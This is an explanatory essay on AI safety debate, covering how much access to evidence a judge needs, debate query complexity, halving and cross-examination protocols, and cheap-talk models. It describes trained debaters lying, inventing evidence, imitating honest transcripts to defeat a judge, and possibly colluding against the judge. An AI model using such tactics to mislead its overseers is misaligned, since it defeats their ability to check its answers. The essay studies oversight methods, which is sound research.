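# How much direct access to the evidence a judge needs for AI debate to work

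## Debate and three ways to count what a judge looks at

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising work that nobody has the time or skill to check directly scalable oversight. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, give the example of an AI-written contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to go through it, but a second AI with an incentive to find faults can point to a few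 bad lines, which a person can judge quickly.

In the debate game, both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, the method used to train the Go program AlphaZero. Copies of a model would debate each other repeatedly, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, developers can end the game once the debaters have stated their answers.

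"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters haven't listed all the merits of Alaska and Bali, but have followed one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are good, each has steered towards the other's weakest point, so that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

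Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, honesty wins and training pushes both debaters towards it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Seven years later, Shah and colleagues still described a version of it as a key requirement that researchers were working to establish. Recent evidence is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that weaker language models acting as judges showed no gains comparable to those of human judges, and that in some settings their accuracy fell.

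Precommitment and consultancy come up throughout the experiments. Precommitment requires each debater to state its answer before the argument starts and stick to it. This hurts liars most, because without the rule they can wait and choose the falsehood that best fits what the judge has already seen. In the 2018 paper's small image experiment, honest debaters won far more often with the rule than without it. In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent. Comparing the two shows whether adding an opponent helps the judge. In the standard form, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes, experimenters assign the answer at random, so with two options the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tests an open version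 in which the consultant picks its own side.

### Why evidence is a separate problem from reasoning

Judges need facts as well as arguments. The vacation debate depends on whether a passport office can deliver in two weeks, and a debater trying to win could make up the answer. Its opponent can call the statement a lie, but could say the same about an honest one. Go doesn't have this problem because all the moves are on the board and a novice who knows the rules can count the score, but most questions that people want answered are less like Go.

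Irving and colleagues consider questions that come with more material than anyone can look at, such as a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. They propose letting the debaters reveal small parts of the material as they argue, such as a region of the picture or a piece of a web page, on the condition that the revealed part cannot be a lie. They point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. If one says heads and the other says tails, they have no simpler claim to argue over, so the judge can only guess.

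The post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), makes the same distinction in a game for human players. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a judge who cannot see it. They may lie, but each may also reveal one pixel, which the software guarantees is genuine. The judge therefore has both a transcript, which is everything the debaters say, true or false, and checks. A check is one look by the judge at one piece of evidence, with a result that the debaters cannot alter. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest how the two can work together. A judge may be able to verify a fact but not know which one to verify, and honest debaters can point to the one that matters.

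Researchers most want to know whether debate works when the debaters are cleverer than the judge. Such debaters were hard to come by in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested simulating the gap by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, and many later experimenters did the same. Shah and colleagues object that hiding information doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a real gap would probably extend to reasoning and persuasiveness. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that debate has helped when the debaters know more than the judge, but has helped little once experimenters remove that advantage. An experiment that hides a text from the judge is therefore direct evidence about access, but only indirect evidence about supervising a smarter system.

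### Some vocabulary from complexity theory

Much of the theory of debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. The input is the string of bits that a question is about, and n is its length. The verifier is the judge modeled as an algorithm. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible, because an algorithm whose steps double with every added bit soon takes too long to run. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether a player can force a win in a Go game with a limit on the number of turns. The base-two logarithm of a number is the number of times one can halve it before reaching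 one. It is 10 for 1,024 and about 20 for a million.

A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle the questions in the class P. If one AI hands the judge a proposed solution, the judge can settle those in NP, whose answers are easy to verify once found. An opponent's reply extends the range again, and so does each further round. The main theorem of the 2018 paper is that perfectly played debates settle exactly the questions in PSPACE when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates this result as the original motivation for the method. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the judge receives the entire question, including the evidence, so it does not show what happens when the judge can read only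 part of it.

### One ledger, three counts

Theoretical papers on debate often claim that the judge needs only a few "queries". The word can refer to three quantities: checks of raw evidence, bits of the transcript that the judge reads, and calls on human judgement. A small example shows how they differ.

A company holds 1,024 invoices, none of them above $10,000. Alice, an AI bookkeeper, states their total, and Bob, another AI, says that the total is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the pile. So Alice writes down a running total after every invoice, starting from zero and finishing at the figure she has stated. If that figure is false, there must be a line where the running total rises by something other than the amount on the invoice. Bob names such a line, say number 613. This format, in which one debater writes out every step and the other points to a single step as wrong, is called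 cross-examination. (The two could instead halve the disputed pile ten times and end, likewise, at one invoice.)

The judge opens invoice 613, which counts as one check. Before that, the judge reads Bob's pointer to the disputed line and the running totals just before and after it. The pointer takes 10 bits, because ten halvings pick out one item among 1,024. Each total takes 30 bits, enough for an amount up to about ten million dollars, counted in cents. The judge therefore reads 70 bits of transcript, while Alice wrote 30,720. The task requires no calls on human judgement, since the judge only reads a printed amount and does a subtraction.

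Suppose the question is instead how much the company spent on legitimate business expenses. Alice has included a $900 dinner on invoice 613, and Bob says it was a birthday party. The judge opens the same invoice and reads the same 70 bits, but somebody now has to decide whether the dinner counts as business. If the judge asks nine accountants and goes with the majority, there are nine calls on human judgement but still only one check. By contrast, a judge with no access to the invoices could read all 30,720 bits and never learn whether the dinner cost $900 or $90.

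Published counts combine these quantities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They introduce it as a count of transcript bits, but their formal definition also lets the verifier query the input and counts those queries equally. For an input of a million bits, they give a figure of around 20 queries. In their cross-examination protocol, the verifier uses nearly all its queries to read which step the second debater disputes, and can use at most two to read raw evidence. The figure of 20 is a best case, since it is the base-2 logarithm of a million, whereas their general upper bound is the logarithm of the size of the computation, plus three. Even for a computation of a trillion elementary steps, that bound is only about 43.

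In an earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), three of the same researchers, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, instead count calls to a human-judgement oracle, which models the human judge as a box that answers simple yes-or-no questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of calls can stay constant however long the computation is, so a person rating a long contract would see only a small, fixed number of sentences. But their oracle also stands for search results and for camera and sensor readings, so opening invoice 613 counts as a call even when it takes no judgement. The follow-up paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), defines a query more narrowly, as a request for human judgement on one particular question.

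Even so, answering a single question can require examining a lot of evidence. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the example of whether a research paper is correct and supports a certain claim. They count a person's direct answer as one call, though the person may have to read thirty pages and rerun an analysis first.

The distinction matters because the three kinds of query take different amounts of work and can go wrong in different ways. Twenty queries could mean a minute of reading or twenty expert opinions. Transcript bits take time to read, and any of them may be false. The debaters can't falsify a check, but somebody has to fetch the evidence, and sometimes nobody can. A call on human judgement takes an expert's time, and the expert may be mistaken.

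### Levels of access

The access budget is the number of checks the judge may make in one debate. Theory and experiment together cover five levels of access.

| Level of access | What the judge sees besides the transcript | In the ledger dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Zero access | Nothing | No invoices |
| One check | One piece of evidence | Invoice 613 |
| Several checks | A fixed, small number of pieces | Five invoices, say |
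| Verified quotes | Excerpts that the debaters choose and software confirms | Scans of whichever invoices Alice and Bob select |
| Whole source | Everything | The full file |

The levels cannot be strictly ranked, because it also matters who chooses what the judge sees. In cross-examination, an opponent chooses. In the experiment described in the forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge chooses, with a budget of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 20 yes-or-no questions about a hidden text. With verified quotes, both debaters choose, including the one who is lying, and a genuine excerpt can mislead if the next sentence retracts it. A judge with verified quotes may therefore see more of the source than a judge with one check and still be less able to catch a lie. When the judge can read the whole source, any benefit from debate has to come from the arguments, since the debaters have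 no facts that the judge could not look up.

Two questions have to be settled with evidence: whether zero access is ever enough, and how much each further check helps. The coin example suggests that zero access isn't enough, but most disputes involve more related facts than a coin toss does. A false story about a dinner has to fit the guest list, the date and the other invoices, and a liar may contradict one of them even if nobody opens the file. In the ledger example, the first check settles the dispute and the remaining 1,023 add nothing, provided that Bob points to the right line and the judge reads the invoice correctly. When those conditions fail, extra checks could help a lot or do harm. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, dishonest debaters won more often when the judge could ask one or two questions than when it could ask none.

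## What proofs show about a judge with no access to the evidence

If the judge has no access to the evidence, a debate can fail no matter how much the debaters argue. Irving and colleagues mention the simplest case, an unrevealed coin. Alice and Bob have both seen the coin, but the judge never will. Alice argues for heads and Bob for tails, whatever the coin shows.

If the coin shows heads, Alice is honest and makes her case. Bob has to lie, and he can do so by saying exactly what he would honestly say if the coin showed tails. If the coin does show tails, Bob honestly says those same things, and Alice can lie by saying what she would have said for heads. The judge then reads the same words in both cases.

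Let p be the probability that the judge answers "heads" after reading that transcript. The judge is right with probability p if the coin shows heads and 1 − p if it shows tails. These probabilities add up to one, so the judge does no better than a coin toss in at least one of the two states. For example, a judge who is right 70% of the time when the coin shows heads is right 30% of the time when it shows tails.

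Debaters answer each other, so the imitation has to work turn by turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such a transcript in their proof that even a judge who makes random choices needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They take two inputs that differ in a single bit and have opposite right answers. Alice opens as an honest Alice would on the first input, and Bob replies to that opening as an honest Bob would on the second. They continue this way to the end. The transcript could have come from an honest Alice and a lying Bob on the first input, or from a lying Alice and an honest Bob on the second. A judge who never reads the bit that differs must therefore treat the two inputs alike.

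In their proof, the judge may read part of the input, so the inputs have to differ in a part the judge doesn't read. A judge with zero access reads none of it, so any two states of the evidence with opposite answers work for the proof. A longer debate or a cleverer judge doesn't change this. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because in the ledger dispute it ends at an invoice that the judge cannot open.

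Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a standard fact about zero-sum games which suggests that this liar would not be rare among trained debaters. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff. At zero access, the payoffs depend on the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what the debaters say. Alice and Bob are therefore playing the same game whether the coin shows heads or tails, and at equilibrium Alice wins equally often in both cases. Self-play that reaches equilibrium would give the honest side no advantage.

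### Where the premises fail

The hidden coin satisfies every premise of this argument, but many disputes don't. One premise is that the liar can describe a full set of facts under which the wrong answer would be right. For a coin, this takes one word. If the question is instead about an invented country whose description only the debaters have, the liar has to make up a different version of the country, with its own wars, treaties and harvests, and keep the account consistent when the other debater attacks it.

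Kovařík and Carey expect this burden to favour honesty. In their version of the cat-or-dog game, one debater says a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The argument continues until someone contradicts their own answer, contradicts an earlier claim, or says something specific enough to verify, such as the colour of one pixel. A judge with no access to the image can still catch both kinds of contradiction, but can only guess when one debater says the pixel is white and the other says it is brown. A liar who can imagine a whole cat and describe it consistently can therefore avoid being caught.

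Current models may not be that good at lying. In the sample debate from *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, which is about an invented continent, the liar has to argue that a blockade weakened one country's economy. It concedes that the country's iron output came to exceed its old bronze output and that the rival lost toll revenue, then calls the first fact misleading and the second a temporary setback. It could have denied both and made up figures. When the stronger judge had no checks, liars won only 1.9% of debates, and the post raises the possibility that the debaters were too weak to build a convincing false case.

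The argument also assumes that the judge knows nothing that favours one story. Suppose the debaters hold a sealed archive and the question is whether the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 or 1991. The judge's chances of answering correctly in the real world and in an imaginary one where the Wall fell in 1991 still add up to one. A judge who always answers "1989" is wrong in the imaginary world, but the debate only takes place in the real one. Debate can also help a judge who is unsure of the year. The judge may remember that Germany reunified in October 1990 but not see the connection until the honest debater points it out, and can then use that memory to check the debaters' answers.

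Background knowledge is less useful when the truth is surprising. Suppose nine companies in ten keep honest books, and the judge knows this but cannot open any of them. If the debate carries no information, the judge does best by always answering "honest", which is right 90% of the time and misses every fraud. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result, treating competitive debate as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send. In the worst equilibrium, the verdict is no better than the judge's prior knowledge would make it, because opposed debaters can always make the transcript uninformative. Debate cannot make the verdict worse than that, since a rational judge can always ignore the transcript.

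Chen and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and is compatible with experiments in which debate helped. But when the judge has no access to the evidence, the equal-payoff property rules out a better equilibrium, so any gain must come from imperfect debaters or from a premise that doesn't hold. Real judges can also do worse than if they ignored the debate. Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models argue over whether an AI-written answer contained a mistake. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to missed errors. The transcripts contained made-up evidence and overconfident claims.

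The argument fails more completely for a logic puzzle. If the judge has all the premises, those premises determine the answer, so there is no second state in which the liar's case would be honest. The liar has to make a false step somewhere, and the opponent can point to it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, of which 41,538 are below half a million. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one of the two halves, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and after about twenty splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge has looked at no outside evidence because the answer doesn't depend on any. The PSPACE theorem covers questions of this kind.

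Most practical questions mix the two kinds. Whether a bridge design is safe depends partly on calculations a judge can follow and partly on the strength of the steel the builder bought. Debate can settle the calculations when the judge has no access to the evidence. If the verdict then depends on the steel, the judge needs a test certificate or some other reason to believe one side.

### Two experts who are not exact opposites

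The remaining premise is that the debaters' interests are strictly opposed. Economists have studied what happens without it. In Crawford and Sobel's (1982) founding model of cheap talk, one informed expert advises a decision-maker who wants something slightly different, and the expert never reveals everything. But Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when a decision has several dimensions, two biased experts can generally reveal the whole truth through talk alone, however large their conflict of interest.

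*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the method with a government budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Neither is biased about healthcare. Suppose the best split of $100 million for the policymaker is $30 million for education, $20 million for the military and $50 million for healthcare, and only the analysts know this.

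The policymaker lets the right-wing analyst's report set the education budget and the left-wing analyst's report set the military budget, and healthcare gets the rest. The left-wing analyst wants more money for education, but her report can only move money between the military and healthcare. On that split she agrees with the policymaker, so she truthfully reports that the military should get 20. For the same reason, the right-wing analyst truthfully reports that education should get 30. The policymaker therefore learns the right budget without checking anything.

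Battaglini's 1999 draft gives the general method for two-dimensional decisions. For each expert, there is a line through the policymaker's ideal outcome along which that outcome is also the expert's favourite. The policymaker lets each expert's report move the outcome only along that expert's line. This works for biases of any size, provided that they point along different lines. If both biases lie on the same line, as exactly opposite biases do, the two experts' lines of shared interest with the policymaker coincide, and their reports no longer cover both dimensions of the decision.

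The recipe also assumes that amounts can take any value, even a negative one. In a real budget, one analyst could report 70 for the military while the other reports 60 for education, which together exceed the budget. The policymaker then knows that somebody has lied but not who. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full honesty is possible only if the policymaker can answer every such conflict with a policy that benefits neither possible liar. In the budget example, spending everything on healthcare would work. No such policy exists when the analysts have large biases in opposite directions.

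The reasoning closely resembles the identical-transcript argument. Suppose Alice reports heads and Bob reports tails. Either the coin landed tails and Alice is lying, or it landed heads and Bob is lying. The judge rewards Alice's lie in the first case by answering "heads" and Bob's lie in the second by answering "tails". Because the game is zero-sum, the judge also can't deter lying by punishing both debaters when they disagree.

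Laboratory results support the exception better than its strongest form. In Lai, Lim and Wang (2011), *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, two senders each shared an interest with the receiver on a different dimension, and receivers identified the true state significantly more often than with one sender. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found full revelation in particular settings, but revelation was usually partial and senders tended to exaggerate.

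Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply a related idea to AI. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which wants good treatment for the patient but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors a model, averaging the models' goals cancels out these preferences and leaves the doctor's own goal. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted average of the models' goals matches the user's, competition can serve the user as well as a perfectly aligned model would, under further conditions on what the models can convey. Unlike in cheap talk, the developers also commit in advance to how each model will converse, and the user knows those rules.

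Strict debate doesn't meet the averaging condition. One debater wants the verdict "heads" and the other wants "tails", and no weighted average of those goals amounts to wanting the verdict that matches the coin. Designers could give the debaters some shared goal, but Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards the two may cooperate against the judge's interests.

### What high accuracy at zero access would mean

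Suppose an experimenter hides the evidence from the judge, rewards two debaters for winning, and finds that the judge is right 90% of the time on questions where both answers were equally likely beforehand. At least one premise must have failed. If the debaters' rewards were opposed and the answers depended on the hidden facts, then the debater defending the wrong answer lied poorly, the question hinted at the answer, or the judge already knew something about the hidden facts.

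A question leaks when its wording or answer options reveal which answer is correct. In the example question from *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the correct answer cites a year and a percentage and the wrong answer contains no figures, so a judge who prefers specific answers would get it right. Asking the judge to choose between the answers without a debate would expose most leaks and most cases in which the judge already knew the answer. This test would miss knowledge that the judge uses only after a debater mentions it, as with German reunification.

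A stricter control follows from the proof. The experimenter could write two versions of every hidden text that make opposite answers correct, keep the question and answer options the same, and run debates on both. Leaks and prior knowledge would help the judge on one version and hurt equally on the other, so if the liars imitated honest debaters perfectly, the judge's accuracy rates on the two versions would add up to 100%. If the sum is higher, the liars failed to say what an honest debater would have said about the other version. The part of the judge's accuracy that comes from this failure is the least likely to last, because better debaters would be better at the imitation.

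## What proofs show about one check between two opposed debaters

Showing the judge one true fact, even the colour of a single pixel, can make a debate work when it would otherwise be hopeless. In the cat-or-dog game, the judge has only the players' arguments, any rectangles they draw to show where something is, and the one pixel each player may reveal. A single pixel by itself is almost no help in telling a cat from a dog.

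Irving and colleagues argue that the limit is not serious. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, because the judge can then see that Alice lied. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that Alice is right, and the judge can treat the pixel as green without seeing it. Alice can then describe the other pixels one by one, and Bob can still use his one reveal to expose a lie about any of them. In principle she could describe the entire photograph this way, and the judge would have a reliable copy after looking at one pixel at most.

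One check also defeats a liar who repeats what an honest debater would say about a different picture. The two pictures differ somewhere, so a full description of the wrong one gets at least one pixel wrong, and the opponent can reveal that pixel. Staying vague doesn't help the liar, because the honest debater will then make specific claims that the liar has to accept or contradict. Contradicting them loses the game, although it would carry no penalty if the judge had no access to the picture.

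In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice honestly argues that an image shows a cat, while Bob argues that it shows a dog. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that there is an eye there, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob then has to invent something about those places too, and they continue until they disagree about a pixel he can't plausibly explain, which Alice reveals to win the debate.

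The evidence for this is informal. The researchers played the game at OpenAI, found it extremely difficult to lie, and reported that the honest player usually won, but they published no win rates and left formal experiments for later. In the post that accompanied the paper, Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct. Some of the honest player's advantage therefore came from being able to answer faster, and an AI that could invent a complete dog in a second would be constrained only by the risk of the judge checking a pixel.

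Even with perfect players, the pixel argument establishes only colours, but the judge was asked about an animal. If Alice and Bob agree that a patch is dark but she calls it a nose and he calls it chest fur, revealing a pixel cannot settle the dispute. Whiskers are a strong sign of a cat, but one pixel cannot show a thin line that stands out against its surroundings. Bob can also tell lies too small to be worth exposing, such as calling a light grey pixel medium grey. To get a proof, theorists need a question in which every step from the evidence to the answer is exact.

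### Halving the dispute

Suppose Alice says that the company has paid exactly 600 of its 1,024 invoices. The true number is 590, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must now say how many of invoices 1 to 512 are paid and how many of invoices 513 to 1,024 are paid. Her two figures have to add up to 600, or the judge will notice the mismatch. The true figures add up to 590, so at least one of hers is false, and Bob names a half where her figure is false.

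Suppose the true figures are 300 and 290, and Alice claims 300 and 300. Bob names the second half. Alice must now divide her 300 between two groups of 256 invoices, where the true figures are 150 and 140. She may try to split the error by claiming 155 and 145, but then both figures are false. Bob picks one and they continue. The rest could go as follows.

| Invoices still in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
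|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 600 | 590 |
| 512 | 300 | 290 |
| 256 | 155 | 150 |
| 128 | 79 | 75 |
| 64 | 41 | 38 |
| 32 | 21 | 19 |
| 16 | 11 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error shrinks from ten invoices to one, but it can't reach zero as long as Bob keeps choosing a false figure. After ten halvings, Alice is left falsely claiming that the company has paid one particular invoice. The judge opens that invoice and rules for Bob. If Alice had truthfully said 590 and Bob had objected anyway, every figure she gave would have been true, and the last invoice would have matched her claim whichever figures Bob chose.

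The size of the lie doesn't change how many rounds Bob needs, so he could have exposed a claim of 591 in the same ten. If Alice had instead marked every invoice as paid or unpaid, with ten false marks, a judge who opened one at random would have had about a 1% chance of finding a false one. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of invoices. A million invoices take twenty rounds and a billion take thirty, and the judge still opens only one.

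This is the same procedure that settled the number of primes below a million, except that the judge's last step is to look at an invoice instead of doing a calculation.

### Cross-examination

Halving takes ten exchanges, while cross-examination takes only one but requires Alice to write much more. After every invoice, she writes the number paid so far, just as she kept a running figure in the dispute over the company's total. Bob then names a line where the number changes by an amount that doesn't fit the invoice.

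Bob has to name a line where an error enters Alice's calculation, because the judge tests only whether a step follows from the previous one. If her count first goes wrong at invoice 613, her figure for invoice 614 is false too, but it may follow correctly from the false figure before it. If it does, Bob loses by naming line 614.

For this dispute the judge reads 32 bits of transcript: 10 for Bob's pointer and 11 for each of the counts just before and after the disputed invoice. Alice has written 11,264 bits. With halving, the whole transcript is only 76 bits if Alice leaves out figures that can be worked out by subtraction, but the judge has to read all of it. In both cases the judge looks at one invoice of raw evidence.

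The technique is older than AI debate. In *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012), a complexity theory paper, one debater writes out successive complete snapshots of a computing machine. The other can mark the places where two neighbouring snapshots break the machine's rules. It can also complain that its opponent is stalling with a snapshot that never ends. Cryptographers developed a similar method for handing a calculation to servers that might cheat. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a protocol by Canetti and colleagues in which two parties who agree on a machine's earlier state but not its later one search for the step where they first disagree, and a referee carries out that step. For AI debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit cross-examination partly to research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the following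 year in *Writeup*.

### Debate query complexity

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned cross-examination into a general theory. They consider yes-or-no questions about n bits of evidence. In the invoice example, bit 613 is 1 if the company has paid invoice 613 and 0 if it hasn't, and the question might be whether the company has paid at least 600 invoices. Alice argues for "no" and Bob for "yes". They take turns adding bits to the transcript for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads bits one at a time, from the evidence or the transcript, and can use each one to decide which to read next.

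A protocol is valid if the debater with the right answer can always win. When the right answer is "no", Alice must have a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good second move, and so on until the judge answers "no". Logicians write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". With a₁, a₂ and so on for Alice's moves and b₁, b₂ and so on for Bob's, the conditions are:

- If the right answer is "no": ∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … the judge answers "no".
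- If the right answer is "yes": ∀a₁ ∃b₁ ∀a₂ ∃b₂ … the judge answers "yes".

These conditions apply to each possible input separately, so the debaters, who both see all the evidence, may base their moves on it. The debate query complexity of a question is the number of bits the judge needs to read under the valid protocol that requires the fewest, however long the transcript is.

To find out how large this number is, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe each question by a circuit, a network of gates that computes the answer from the evidence. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from the evidence to the answer.

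The first bound is that the query complexity is at most the depth plus one. Suppose the 1,024 invoices are in 32 folders of 32, and the question is whether every folder contains a paid invoice. Alice, who argues for "no", has to name a folder without one, say folder 17. Bob, who argues for "yes", has to name a paid invoice in that folder, say number 530. The judge opens that invoice. If folder 17 has no paid invoices, any invoice Bob names there will be unpaid, and if every folder has one, he can name a paid invoice in whichever folder Alice picks.

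In circuit terms, the two debaters have traced a path from the answer to a single piece of evidence. At an AND gate claimed to be 0, Alice points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate that Bob says is 1, he points to an input that is 1. Each level adds one bit to the transcript, so for this ten-level circuit the judge reads ten bits of transcript and one bit of evidence. In the worst case, a judge working alone might have to open all 1,024 invoices.

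For calculations that run through a long chain of steps, the depth bound is poor. A circuit with a million inputs might have a depth of a million and a trillion gates, and the depth bound would then allow a million queries. Cross-examination gives a much better figure, because it depends on the logarithm of the size:

query complexity ≤ log(size) + 3

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write down the value of every gate. Bob then either accepts her calculation or points to a gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log(size) bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs. If an input is a piece of evidence, the judge reads the evidence itself rather than Alice's claim about it. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice has written "yes" there, because she has conceded. Otherwise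 Alice wins.

A small example shows why Alice can't avoid being caught. A company may pay a bill if it is signed and the goods have arrived, or if it is a standing order and the amount is unchanged. A circuit for this rule has an AND gate for each pair of conditions and an OR gate that combines them. Suppose the bill is signed, the goods have arrived, and the other two conditions are false. The right answer is "yes", but Alice argues for "no", so she has to claim that the OR gate outputs 0.

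If she admits that the first AND gate is 1 and still writes 0 for the OR gate, the OR gate is wrong, and the judge can see this from the values she wrote. If she writes 0 for the first AND gate as well, the OR gate follows from its inputs, but the AND gate is wrong, and the judge finds this by looking at the signature and the delivery record. She can choose which gate is wrong, but she can't avoid an error, because correct gates applied to the true evidence give the true answer. When "no" is the right answer, she writes the true value of every gate, and Bob has no error to point to.

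For a calculation with three gates, the judge reads up to five bits to settle a question about four bits. The method reduces the judge's reading only for large calculations, and even then most of the bits the judge reads are Bob's pointer.

| Gates in the calculation | Bits of Bob's pointer | Other bits read | Raw evidence among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 20 | 3 | At most 2 |
| A trillion | 40 | 3 | At most 2 |
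| A million trillion | 60 | 3 | At most 2 |

A small change reduces the raw evidence the judge must read to one bit. Alice first copies out all the evidence, and Bob may point to either a bad copy or a bad gate. If he points to a copy, the judge compares it with the original bit. If he points to a gate, the judge needs only Alice's own figures. This change makes the pointer about one bit longer. So in this theory, one check of the raw evidence is enough for any question that a circuit can answer, provided that the judge is willing to read the pointer.

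### From long calculations to PSPACE

Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's work. Under the 2018 theorem, debates can settle every question in PSPACE, but the judge has to read the whole transcript and may need n² or n³ steps to reach a verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a stage after the same debate. Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that step. For a million bits of evidence, a judge who would have needed n² steps now reads about 43 bits, and one who would have needed n³ steps reads about 63.

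This gives their main theorem, that the questions a debate can settle with O(log n) queries (at most a fixed multiple of log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the algorithm also receives a help sheet of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not its contents.

The converse also holds, so a debate with so few queries can't settle anything outside that class. Across all possible debates, a judge with a × log n queries can look at fewer than nᵃ places, which is a polynomial number. Debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads, because an honest debater can imagine some reply from the opponent and continue from there. The transcript then has polynomial length too. The judge's strategy fits in a table that lists where to look next after each possible series of bits, and that table can serve as the help sheet.

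Once Alice and Bob have cross-examined the judge's calculation, cross-examining the short check that replaced it doesn't reduce the number of queries further, and each attempt can add three. The method also requires both debaters to know exactly how the judge reaches a verdict. That is easy when the judge is a published algorithm, but nobody can write out the steps by which a person decides who won an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model or another system whose workings the debaters can't follow.

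### How the reach of a judge grows

The logarithm also sets a minimum. A judge who reads one bit can react to it in two ways, and so has two possible places to look next. After the next bit there are four possible places, then eight. With q queries, the number of places the judge might ever look at is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(q−1) = 2^q − 1

even though the judge looks at only q of them in any one debate. If the right answer can depend on any of the n bits of evidence, every one of them has to be among these places. Otherwise there would be two inputs that differ only in a bit the judge never reads, and a transcript that fits both. So 2^q must be larger than n, and q must be larger than log n.

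Each further query therefore roughly doubles the number of places the judge can cover. Ten queries cover up to 1,023 places, twenty cover about a million, and thirty cover about a billion. Any protocol needs at least eleven queries to settle the question about the 1,024 invoices, and the debate about the folders used eleven.

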